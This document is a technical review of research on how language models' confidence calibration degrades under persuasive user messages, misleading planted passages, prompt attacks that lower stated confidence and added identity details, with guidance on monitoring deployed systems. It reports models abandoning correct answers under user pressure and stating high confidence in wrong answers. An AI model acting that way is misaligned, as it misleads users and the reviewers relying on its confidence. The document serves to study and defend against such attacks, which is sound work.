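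### Calibration at each turn of a conversation

*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring calibration separately at each turn. Its metric, ECE@T, is ordinary ECE calculated only from the answers at turn T. Pooling the turns can hide poor calibration at a single turn. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the ECE of answer likelihood was 0.064 at the first turn and 0.264 at the second, but 0.094 across all turns pooled.

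After the first answer, the simulated user replied with one of eight kinds of persuasive message, ranging from mild doubt to an insult, only one of which proposed a different answer. Averaged over the existing confidence methods and three question sets, ECE rose between the first and second turns by 0.10 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.10 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.03 for Gemma 2 9B. Llama's answer went from right to wrong in 24% of the conversations in which its likelihood rose after the message, so rising confidence was not a reliable sign that the answer was right.

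On the same model and question set that Tran used, Zhang and colleagues got the opposite result for stated confidence, with ECE rising from 0.436 to 0.582. The studies used different prompts, messages and methods of marking answers, but the most important difference may be whether the model was underconfident or overconfident to begin with. A fall in accuracy reduces underconfidence and increases overconfidence. In Tran's study, the model stated very low confidence. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether stated confidence was too high or too low, but if it was too high, as it often is, that would explain the opposite results. ECE for answer likelihood rose in both studies.

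A comparison that Zhang and colleagues ran for another purpose suggests where much of the damage to likelihood comes from. They recalculated the likelihood of each answer given only the original question, without the rest of the conversation. The table shows ECE on TriviaQA at the first and second turns, along with results for MTCal, their proposed correction.

| Model | Likelihood given the whole conversation | Likelihood given only the question | MTCal |
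|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064, 0.264 | 0.076, 0.081 | 0.050, 0.023 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.241, 0.334 | 0.236, 0.247 | 0.077, 0.031 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.102, 0.155 | 0.092, 0.103 | 0.083, 0.092 |

The ECE of likelihood barely changed between turns when the conversation was left out. A model may give an answer a high likelihood after a user has argued for it, but a much lower one given the question alone. Leaving out the conversation needs no training, but it would also discard anything true that the user had added. Zhang and colleagues do not present it as a defense or report whether it preserves AUROC.

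MTCal is a small neural network that reads the model's internal activations and outputs a confidence. To train it, the researchers sort the answers at each turn into bins by likelihood and calculate the accuracy in each bin. The network learns to output the accuracy of the bin an answer falls into, by minimizing the average of

(accuracy of the answer's bin at that turn − MTCal's confidence)²

This target explains the low ECE but also limits the method. Two answers in the same bin at the same turn have the same target, even if one is right and the other is wrong. A network that learned the target perfectly would therefore only recalibrate likelihood separately for each turn. This would correct the confidence values at the second turn but would not restore any discrimination that likelihood had lost there, and likelihood had lost most of its discrimination in Tran's experiment.

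The Brier scores fit this reading. For Llama 3.1 8B, MTCal scored 0.200 on TriviaQA and 0.228 on the harder Natural Questions set, counting all turns. UNC can't exceed 0.25, so if REL is close to zero, as the low ECE suggests, RES is at most about 0.05 on TriviaQA and 0.02 on Natural Questions. The confidence scores would then match how often the model is right but not separate right answers from wrong ones very well.

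MTCal was also trained only on conversations in which the user tried to persuade the model. It transferred with little loss from TriviaQA to the two other question sets, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it on ordinary follow-up questions. If second-turn accuracy is much higher with ordinary users, a correction fitted to persuasive users could make the model's confidence too low. Using MTCal also requires access to the model's activations, which most commercial providers do not offer.

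### Confident errors from misleading passages

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, put the false information in a passage instead of a user's message. They took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, each with a passage that supports the right answer. They then had a language model rewrite the passages to include plausible errors. Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Fanar 9B, an Arabic-centered model, answered each question 15 times under three conditions: with no passage, the correct passage and the misleading one.

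Over repeated answers to the same question, the models were usually right nearly every time when given a correct passage, and most often wrong nearly every time when given a misleading one. The researchers then looked at questions that a model had answered correctly more than 60% of the time without a passage and less than 40% of the time with the misleading one. On these questions, the distribution of uncertainty became narrower and shifted towards low values in all three models, most strongly in Gemma. Uncertainty should have risen if it reflected the conflict between the passage and what the models could already answer.

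The uncertainty measure uses logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. If a₁ to a_K are the K highest logits, then

uncertainty = K / Σ(aₖ + 1)

so higher logits mean lower uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this by asking Qwen2.5-7B who the US president is. Without a passage, it answered "Joe Biden", and its first token had a logit of 30.6. A passage saying that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election produced that name instead, with a logit of 45.3.

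The example also shows that this measure cannot be used to calculate calibration, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Judging by the five highest logits, the first token of "Joe" already had a probability of about 98%, so the false passage could add at most two percentage points even though it raised the logit by half. The study reports the shifts in uncertainty as plots, without ECE or Brier scores. Choosing questions that the model consistently got wrong also favors confident errors, since a model split between two answers would often have missed the 40% cutoff.

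Still, the result matters for discrimination, because correct passages lowered uncertainty too. A system that retrieves some accurate passages and some misleading ones would therefore produce right and wrong answers with similarly low uncertainty, and recalibration cannot fix that.

Zhou and colleagues also trained probes to detect wrong answers from the model's activations. The table compares their probe on the answer's last token with the average log-probability of all the answer's tokens. This average ranks answers exactly as Tran's likelihood does.

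| Model | Signal | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Log-probability | 0.591 | 0.774 | 0.635 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Probe | 0.794 | 0.812 | 0.703 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Log-probability | 0.545 | 0.806 | 0.683 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Probe | 0.728 | 0.810 | 0.834 |
| Fanar 9B | Log-probability | 0.597 | 0.774 | 0.757 |
| Fanar 9B | Probe | 0.706 | 0.739 | 0.790 |

The probe had the higher AUROC in eight of the nine comparisons, by a wide margin on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. These tests appear to have been run without added passages, so they do not show that the probe detects errors caused by misleading passages. Tran's probe lost most of its advantage over chance once a user intervened. A probe intended for use with retrieved text needs to be tested on answers that false passages have changed.

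True passages can also mislead models. In another experiment, Tran tested four models on questions each had already answered correctly twice, this time adding a real sentence from a document about the question. The sentence did not contain the answer, but the prompt presented it as retrieved evidence. Only 30% to 78% of the answers were still right, depending on the model.

### Attacks on stated confidence

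An attacker may also want to change a model's confidence, for example to make a system send too many cases to human reviewers. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) searched automatically for small changes to a prompt that would lower a model's stated confidence. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on general, medical and reasoning questions.

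In Obadinma and Zhu's study, the strongest attack lowered average confidence by 29.5 percentage points, but most had much smaller effects. They report notable underconfidence after the attacks. If a model starts out overconfident, such an attack can make its calibration look better before making it worse. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every question and is right 60% of the time. If an attack reduces its stated confidence to 70% and its accuracy to 50%, ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.20 even though its answers are worse. AUROC is 0.50 before and after the attack because the model states the same confidence on every question.

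A control with random words separated the effect on confidence from the effect on answers. Adding 20 random words related to confidence changed 45% of Llama-3-8B's originally right answers but lowered its average stated confidence by only 0.3 points. Words chosen to lower confidence changed 56% of the right answers and lowered confidence by 10.3 points. Much of the damage to the answers therefore came from adding almost any stray text, which hardly lowered stated confidence. GPT-3.5 was far more stable. The random words changed 6% of its right answers, and the chosen words changed 7%.

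Stated confidence depended surprisingly little on the question. As Obadinma and Zhu deleted more of the question's most important words, the answers changed more often, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even when most of the question was gone. Attacks designed only to cause errors lowered stated confidence by no more than 5%. The usual danger is therefore that an overconfident model becomes less accurate while its confidence barely changes. ECE falls only if the attack is designed to lower confidence or the model was underconfident to begin with, like Tran's.

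Two common defenses, rephrasing the prompt and averaging over slightly altered copies of it, often changed the stated confidence even without an attack. A developer who adopted them would need to measure calibration again on clean inputs.

### Identity details in medical questions

A detail can disturb a model's confidence without supporting any answer. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) added one sentence about the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both to 2,364 questions from US medical licensing exams. They excluded questions about psychiatry and those that already mentioned sexual orientation or religion, so the added sentence should rarely have changed the correct answer.

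Nine models answered each question ten times, choosing among four options. The confidence signal was one minus the normalized entropy of the ten choices, so it is 1 when all ten agree and 0 when they are spread evenly. The table shows five of the models and the change after adding a statement that the patient identifies as homosexual. The absolute changes in the Brier score are calculated from the published percentages.

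| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Change in Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.6% (−0.3) | 0.212 (+0.019) | 0.768 (+0.005) | +0.009 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.8% (−3.4) | 0.258 (+0.019) | 0.699 (+0.011) | +0.009 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.3% (−2.9) | 0.049 (+0.019) | 0.860 (−0.022) | +0.023 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% (−7.2) | 0.050 (+0.019) | 0.901 (−0.032) | +0.032 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% (−1.4) | 0.055 (0.000) | 0.801 (+0.003) | +0.004 |

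The sentence worsened calibration, measured by ECE, by almost exactly the same amount in the first four models, but it worsened ranking, measured by AUROC, only in the two large ones. AUROC rose slightly in the two small models, by amounts that could easily be chance. ECE alone does not show this difference between the small and large models. Part of the increase in ECE may come from adding any sentence, since saying that the patient identifies as heterosexual raised it by 0.003 to 0.011 in these four models.

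The Brier scores are harder to interpret because accuracy changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy stayed near 55%, where UNC barely changes with accuracy, so the increase in its Brier score must come mostly from REL or RES. The AUROC suggests REL. For the three larger models, the fall in accuracy would raise UNC by about 0.019, 0.034 and 0.010, which is most or all of the increase in each Brier score. These are rough estimates, because the published accuracy uses one answer per question while the Brier score uses the majority answer of ten.

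GPT-5.1's ECE did not change, and its lower accuracy is enough to explain its higher Brier score, although Testoni and Calixto describe the result as a significant loss of calibration. The same applies when GPT-5.1 answered in its own words instead of choosing an option. Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 65.4%, which would raise UNC by 0.013, and the Brier score rose by about the same amount.

Lower accuracy is still harmful, and confidence does not always fall with it. In one open-ended case, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to cirrhosis of the liver. When the question also described the patient as homosexual, the model attributed the kidney failure to HIV, which nothing else in the case supported, and its confidence remained high.

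## Choosing a diagnostic for deployment monitoring

A developer who monitors a system in use makes several decisions with its confidence, and no single measure suits all of them.

| Decision | Measure | Data needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answers should a person check? | AUROC, and errors plotted against the share of questions answered | Past answers with known outcomes | Stated percentages that are all too high |
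| Is a stated probability high enough to act on? | REL, and the observed frequency near the cutoff | Many outcomes near the cutoff | Confidence that hardly varies |
| Would recalibration repair an attack's damage? | Changes in REL and RES, with AUROC to show which way the ranking runs | The same questions in clean and attacked runs, with outcomes | Attacks unlike the one in the test |
| Is something misleading the system now? | Movement and results on test questions, compared with a clean period | Logs from the clean period | Attacks that push forecasts further the way they already leaned |

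### Choosing which answers to check

People can check only some of a system's answers, so its confidence has to be lowest where the answers are wrong. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, and recalibrated the confidence scores until calibration was nearly perfect. The scores still ranked right answers above wrong ones only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting errors from 25% to 5% by withholding the least confident answers meant discarding 52% of the right answers. That share would fall to about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

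The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system leaves unanswered. The share of questions answered correctly falls from 75% to 36%, so about 12% of the answers given are wrong (5 in every 41). Some users will want at most 5% of the answers they receive to be wrong. The curves from which Yona and colleagues drew their scores imply that meeting that target would eliminate about 97% of the right answers, although this figure depends heavily on the shape of the curves at very high confidence.

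Published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, according to the same paper. Some of the studies behind this range used GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, so current models may do better. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve of correct answers kept against errors made, because AUROC averages over many cutoffs nobody would use.

A model can perform far worse at a useful cutoff than its AUROC suggests. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models on the same multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Grimbly then measured what share of the African-language questions a model could answer, most confident first, without exceeding its English error rate. The average was 7.6%. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 50.8%, so low accuracy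 and weak ranking each explain about half of the shortfall from 100%. Grimbly chose the cutoffs in hindsight, and cutoffs fixed in advance would probably do worse.

Yona and colleagues would prefer models to give uncertain answers with a suitable warning rather than withhold them, so that users still get the ones that are right. They would judge the warnings by how consistently the model repeats its answer, whether or not the answer is true. This gives little protection against misleading evidence, because a model that firmly states the same false claim every time would pass.

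### Acting on a stated probability

A rule that uses the confidence value itself needs calibration as well as good ranking. Suppose checking an answer costs 1 unit and missing an error costs 10, so checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10%. A system states 95% confidence in answers that are right only 80% of the time. Because its stated chance of error is 5%, nobody checks these answers, and they cost an average of 2 units each, compared with 1 if they had been checked. The system could cause this loss even with an AUROC of 0.80, like the exaggerating forecaster.

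*Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, an appraisal of AI tools for antimicrobial resistance, makes the same distinction. A model that discriminates well but is uncalibrated can still rank patients for review, or run at a fixed cutoff if someone has measured the error rates at that cutoff on outside data. But it cannot support a cutoff chosen on the assumption that 0.3 means a 30% risk. In the example above, a developer who had measured a 20% error rate among answers given with "95%" confidence would check those answers without correcting the stated number. The developer would need to repeat the measurement whenever the evidence changed.

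A cutoff can also determine when a model looks for more evidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested five open models whose average AUROCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.81. Their average ECE was between 0.11 and 0.26, because confidence tended to jump from near zero to near one. On TriviaQA, retrieving passages only for low-confidence questions produced 95% of the possible gain in accuracy with 58% of the retrievals. This saves computation, but it brings in outside text on the questions where the model is least sure and where a false passage is probably most persuasive.

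### How clinical models have changed in use

Clinical prediction models provide long records of how calibration changes after deployment, though none of the studies below involved an attack. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes several models built on 2003 data to predict kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals. Through 2012, their AUROC stayed at about 0.75, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. The calibration of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, drifted further. In British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

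Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, found a milder version of this pattern. Using a 2015 survey of US high-school students, they fitted a score to identify those who reported a suicide attempt in the past year, then applied it unchanged to four later surveys. AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860. The score overestimated average risk in three of the four surveys, most in 2017, when the observed rate was 82.5% of the predicted rate.

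Ranking can stay accurate through such changes because they affect most cases in a similar way. If better care halves every patient's odds of dying, all the old predictions are too high, but they still put the patients in the right order. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* calls this level drift, which re-estimating the baseline risk can correct. In structural drift, the predictors' weights are out of date and the model needs refitting. In Polish intensive-care records from 2010 to 2020, 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed significantly between periods. The model as a whole still showed only level drift, because the changes partly cancelled out.

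Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, studied four AI systems at a large healthcare organization and found that calibration often drifted before AUROC changed detectably. Changes in the availability and timing of data were more strongly linked to the decline than changes in the patient population.

These results are a good reason to monitor calibration, but an attack on a few questions is different from clinical drift. In the constructed case, reversing a small random share of forecasts mostly destroyed resolution and barely changed REL, so a developer who monitored only calibration would see almost no change.

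### What recalibration repairs

*CRS-Bench* (Lin, Ren et al., 2026) compared 15 pretrained image models on skin, eye and chest images. In six tests, recalibration reduced ECE by 54% to 77% and left AUROC essentially unchanged. For one model on eye photographs, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.034.

Degrading images with faults such as blur, noise and low contrast raised ECE on skin images by 0.113 for MedGemma and 0.094 for MedSigLIP, although both models still discriminated well. Across 43 combinations of model and data set, loss of discrimination and loss of calibration correlated at 0.63, so measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other.

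In Grimbly's experiment, recalibration cut ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the models could still answer only 7.5% of the questions at their English error rate.

Recalibration also requires recent outcomes, and Ma and colleagues tested how many are needed. Their simplest correction shifted every prediction by the same amount in log-odds. It brought calibration within their chosen limits in 76% to 88% of trials with 1,000 new records, and in 92% to 100% with 2,000. Refitting the whole model on 250 records lowered AUROC by about 0.04, because a typical sample of that size contained only 19 to 27 attempts. In 2021 the old score was already well calibrated, so updating it mainly added noise.

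A correction fitted to clean data can fail under attack because it assumes that a stated probability will always correspond to the same accuracy. Suppose a cautious model states 65% confidence on answers that are right 80% of the time, so a developer corrects 65% to 80%. Misleading passages then reduce accuracy to 20% on some questions, while the model still states 65%. On those questions, the correction raises the squared gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.45² = 0.20 to 0.60² = 0.36. Similarly, Ferdous's recalibration on clean photographs made confidence worse on dark ones.

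If the model is overconfident on clean data, a correction fitted to that data lowers its confidence, which helps a little under attack. But if the correction lowers confidence from 95% to 80% and accuracy has fallen to 20%, confidence is still 60 percentage points too high.

### How many questions a monitor needs

Chance inflates both REL and RES in small samples, because squaring makes every random difference positive. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* sets out a correction by Ferro and Fricker, which subtracts the same amount from both terms:

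(1/N) Σ fₖ(1 − fₖ) × nₖ/(nₖ − 1)

The correction then adds UNC/(N − 1) to RES. When an attack reverses a tenth of the forecasts in the constructed case, REL is 0.0036 on 100 questions. Subtracting 0.0039 gives a corrected REL of −0.0003. The true REL cannot be negative, so a negative estimate means the sample contains no evidence of miscalibration. RES falls only from 0.0576 to 0.0562.

The correction removes most of the bias but doesn't reduce the noise. The same paper reports results from 100 simulated sets of 250 forecasts, using a forecaster with a true REL of 0.034. The correction changed the average error in REL from +0.0032 to −0.0012, and the average error in RES from +0.0032 to −0.0003. But individual estimates of REL still had a standard deviation of about 0.012.

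The bias also grows with the number of distinct forecast values. *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2026) gives the upward bias in the reliability term of a logarithmic score as the number of distinct values divided by twice the number of questions. A developer would need five times as many questions with ten values as with two to keep the bias the same.

AUROC needs large samples too. Suppose it falls from 0.80 to 0.74, as it does when an attack reverses a tenth of the calibrated forecaster's forecasts. With two forecast values, and half of the questions turning out yes, the variance of a measured AUROC is a(1 − a)/N, where a is the true value. Comparing two separate periods of N questions each adds their variances, 0.160/N and 0.192/N, for a total of 0.352/N. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the difference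 of 0.06 must be about 2.8 standard errors, so

N = 2.8² × 0.352 / 0.06² ≈ 770

questions in each period. The same calculation applies to confidence in answers, with right and wrong in place of yes and no. If only a tenth of the answers are wrong, the number rises to about 2,100, because AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones and there are few wrong ones to compare.

Running the same questions with and without the attack takes far fewer questions than using a separate set for each condition, because only the reversed forecasts change. On average, 8% of all forecasts move from the right side of 50% to the wrong side, and 2% move the other way. The variance of the change in AUROC is then about 0.096/N, where N is the number of questions, so about 210 questions are enough to detect the change.

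In a mixed set of questions, the base rate, UNC and RES depend on how each question is worded, because "Will the interest rate reach 4%?" and "Will it stay below 4%?" have opposite answers. Merkle and Hartman therefore average the terms over many random ways of labelling the answers. They also weight the forecasts so that a question with 200 daily forecasts counts no more than a question with one. Those 200 forecasts share a single outcome, so they should not count as 200 independent questions in the sample-size formula either.

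### Outcomes that arrive late

Forecasts can take months to resolve, and the outcomes that arrive first can be misleading. Suppose a calibrated system states 20% for each of 100 events that might happen within a year. After six months, perhaps ten have happened, and the rest are unresolved because they still could. A developer who scored only the resolved questions would conclude that events given 20% always happen. Developers can avoid this error by waiting to score a batch until every deadline in it has passed.

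Some tools estimate accuracy without outcome data. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) discusses the main open-source method, which treats the model's confidence as the chance that each prediction is right. If calibration has drifted, the estimate is biased, usually upward. For the reversed forecaster, this method would estimate 80% accuracy when the true figure is 20%.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement about new inputs, between models that fit the original data equally well, as a sign that performance may have deteriorated. If the data has changed in harmless ways, the models should still agree. The method worked on image and healthcare data, although its detection rate varied between runs. It could miss errors caused by a fabricated article, because models that read the same article may all accept it.

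In Kopanitsa's four systems, missing inputs and data delays gave earlier warning than outcomes did. For a forecaster that searches the news, a developer could similarly log how many sources each forecast used and how many of them were new to the system. These logs would be available immediately, though they would not show whether a source is false.

Once outcomes arrive regularly, a developer can monitor calibration continuously. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) uses a control chart, which adds up small signs of miscalibration until the total crosses a limit. In its image-classification test, the chart gave no alarm until a new subtype of object appeared. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a system for hospital patients with COVID-19 that checked calibration over the latest 2,000 patients, repeated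 the check after every 500 new patients, and updated the models when miscalibration passed a threshold. A forecaster with a few hundred resolved questions a year would take years to fill a window that size, which is too slow for monitoring.

### Finding a few attacked inputs

If an attack reverses one forecast in 100, AUROC falls only from 0.80 to 0.794. Detecting that fall would take about 70,000 questions in each period. Among the attacked questions alone, AUROC is 0.20, and 30 of them would be more than enough to detect the drop.

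A developer does not know which questions attackers have targeted, but can split the results by the evidence behind each answer. One useful split separates answers that rest on a single source from those with several independent sources. Another separates sources published before the question from those published after it. For a chatbot, the developer can separate conversations in which the user disputed an answer from the rest.

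If the developer splits the monitoring data into 40 groups and tests each at the 5% level, two groups on average will raise false alarms even when nothing is wrong. The developer should therefore choose the groups in advance and set a stricter significance level.

Differences in question difficulty can look like the effects of an attack. In Grimbly's data, English AUROC was 0.82 on all the questions but 0.54 on the hardest tenth. Comparisons between groups or periods therefore need questions of similar difficulty.

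Test questions with known answers let a developer measure accuracy without waiting for outcomes. The developer can run them regularly, with and without a planted false passage, and compare accuracy and confidence to measure how vulnerable the system is. The test questions can reveal an attack in progress only if they draw on the same sources as users' questions and cover subjects that an attacker has targeted. Well-known questions are a poor choice because the model may have memorized the answers and may be less affected by false passages than it would be on unfamiliar subjects.

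*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* suggests scoring such tests more strictly, by comparing versions of a model only on the questions that one version answered correctly and another did not. For Marin 8B on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the probability the model gave to its answer, summed over different wordings, had an AUROC of 0.886 on the full set, while a confidence signal trained on the versions being tested had 0.890. The gap was much larger on the questions where correctness had changed, with AUROCs of 0.760 and 0.825.

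A developer could build the same kind of set from clean and attacked runs to find confidence signals that depend only on the question. Repeating the test after each model update would show whether the signal still worked.

### A forecast that jumps after one article

The movement test can flag a suspicious change before the outcome is known. If a forecast goes from 0.15 to 0.85 after the system reads one article, movement is 0.70² = 0.49 and uncertainty is unchanged, so all of the movement is excess.

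A genuine surprise produces the same figures. If a finance minister whom everyone expected to stay announces a resignation, the forecast probability of departure should rise sharply. The test allows for such rises only on average, because other forecasts of 15% should fall when no such news arrives.

If news moves every 15% forecast either to 85% or to 0%, the jump to 85% must happen in 17.6% of cases (0.15/0.85) for the average to stay at 15%. If clearly more than 17.6% of these forecasts jump to 85% over a long period, either the original forecasts were too low or the system is overreacting.

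Language models may also change their forecasts too much in response to genuine evidence, as those in Akke and colleagues' experiments did, so a developer should compare a system's rate of large jumps with its own rate in a period without attacks, not with zero. Suppose that on ordinary days 2% of forecasts move by 50 points or more after one article. A day with six or more such jumps among 100 forecasts would then happen by chance less than 2% of the time, or about once every two months. This would be a good reason to read the articles behind the jumps, but it would not prove an attack, because one important event can move several related forecasts at once. The baseline is useless if the attack had already begun when the developer recorded it.

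Rerunning a forecast without the article shows how much the forecast depends on it. If the forecast returns to about 0.15, the article caused the change, but the article may still be true. Genuine breaking news often has only one source at first, and waiting for confirmation would delay the response.

### An audit of a deployed on-device model

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, August 2026) audited a deployed product, the language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple makes available to app developers on its devices. Developers can read the model's answers but not its token probabilities. On about 2,900 factual answers, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%. ECE was 0.70, and AUROC was 0.47, with a confidence interval from 0.456 to 0.485.

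These figures imply that the model answered correctly about 29% of the time. Recalibration would only bring its confidence close to 29% on every answer, which would not show which answers to check.

Users could not have spotted the errors from the text either. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier on 15 visible features, such as length, hedging words and stated confidence. It separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55.

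Agreement among five repeated answers worked better than any signal from a single answer. It had an AUROC of 0.75 on TriviaQA and 0.79 on mathematics problems, while no single-answer signal exceeded 0.68. Pandey and colleagues then withheld answers that had too little agreement. On 103 factual questions, this raised accuracy from 43% to 83% but left only 28% of the questions answered.

Before filtering, the model got 44 questions right and 59 wrong. Filtering left 24 right answers and 5 wrong ones. This reduced errors from 57% to 5% of all questions, but it also removed 45% of the right answers. That loss is similar to the 52% in Yona and colleagues' simulation, although the audit started from a much higher error rate and used few questions.

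The filter also worked on questions with a false premise, such as those about something that does not exist. Confident false answers fell from 75% to 3%, presumably because the model invented a different answer each time. A planted passage, however, would suggest the same false answer every time. Zhou and colleagues' models often gave consistently wrong answers after reading misleading passages, so a filter based on agreement might let those errors through, though the audit did not test this.

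Pandey and colleagues released their questions and code so that others can repeat the audit. But they did not record the model build or the operating-system version, so if a later audit gave different results, it would be hard to tell whether an update caused the difference.
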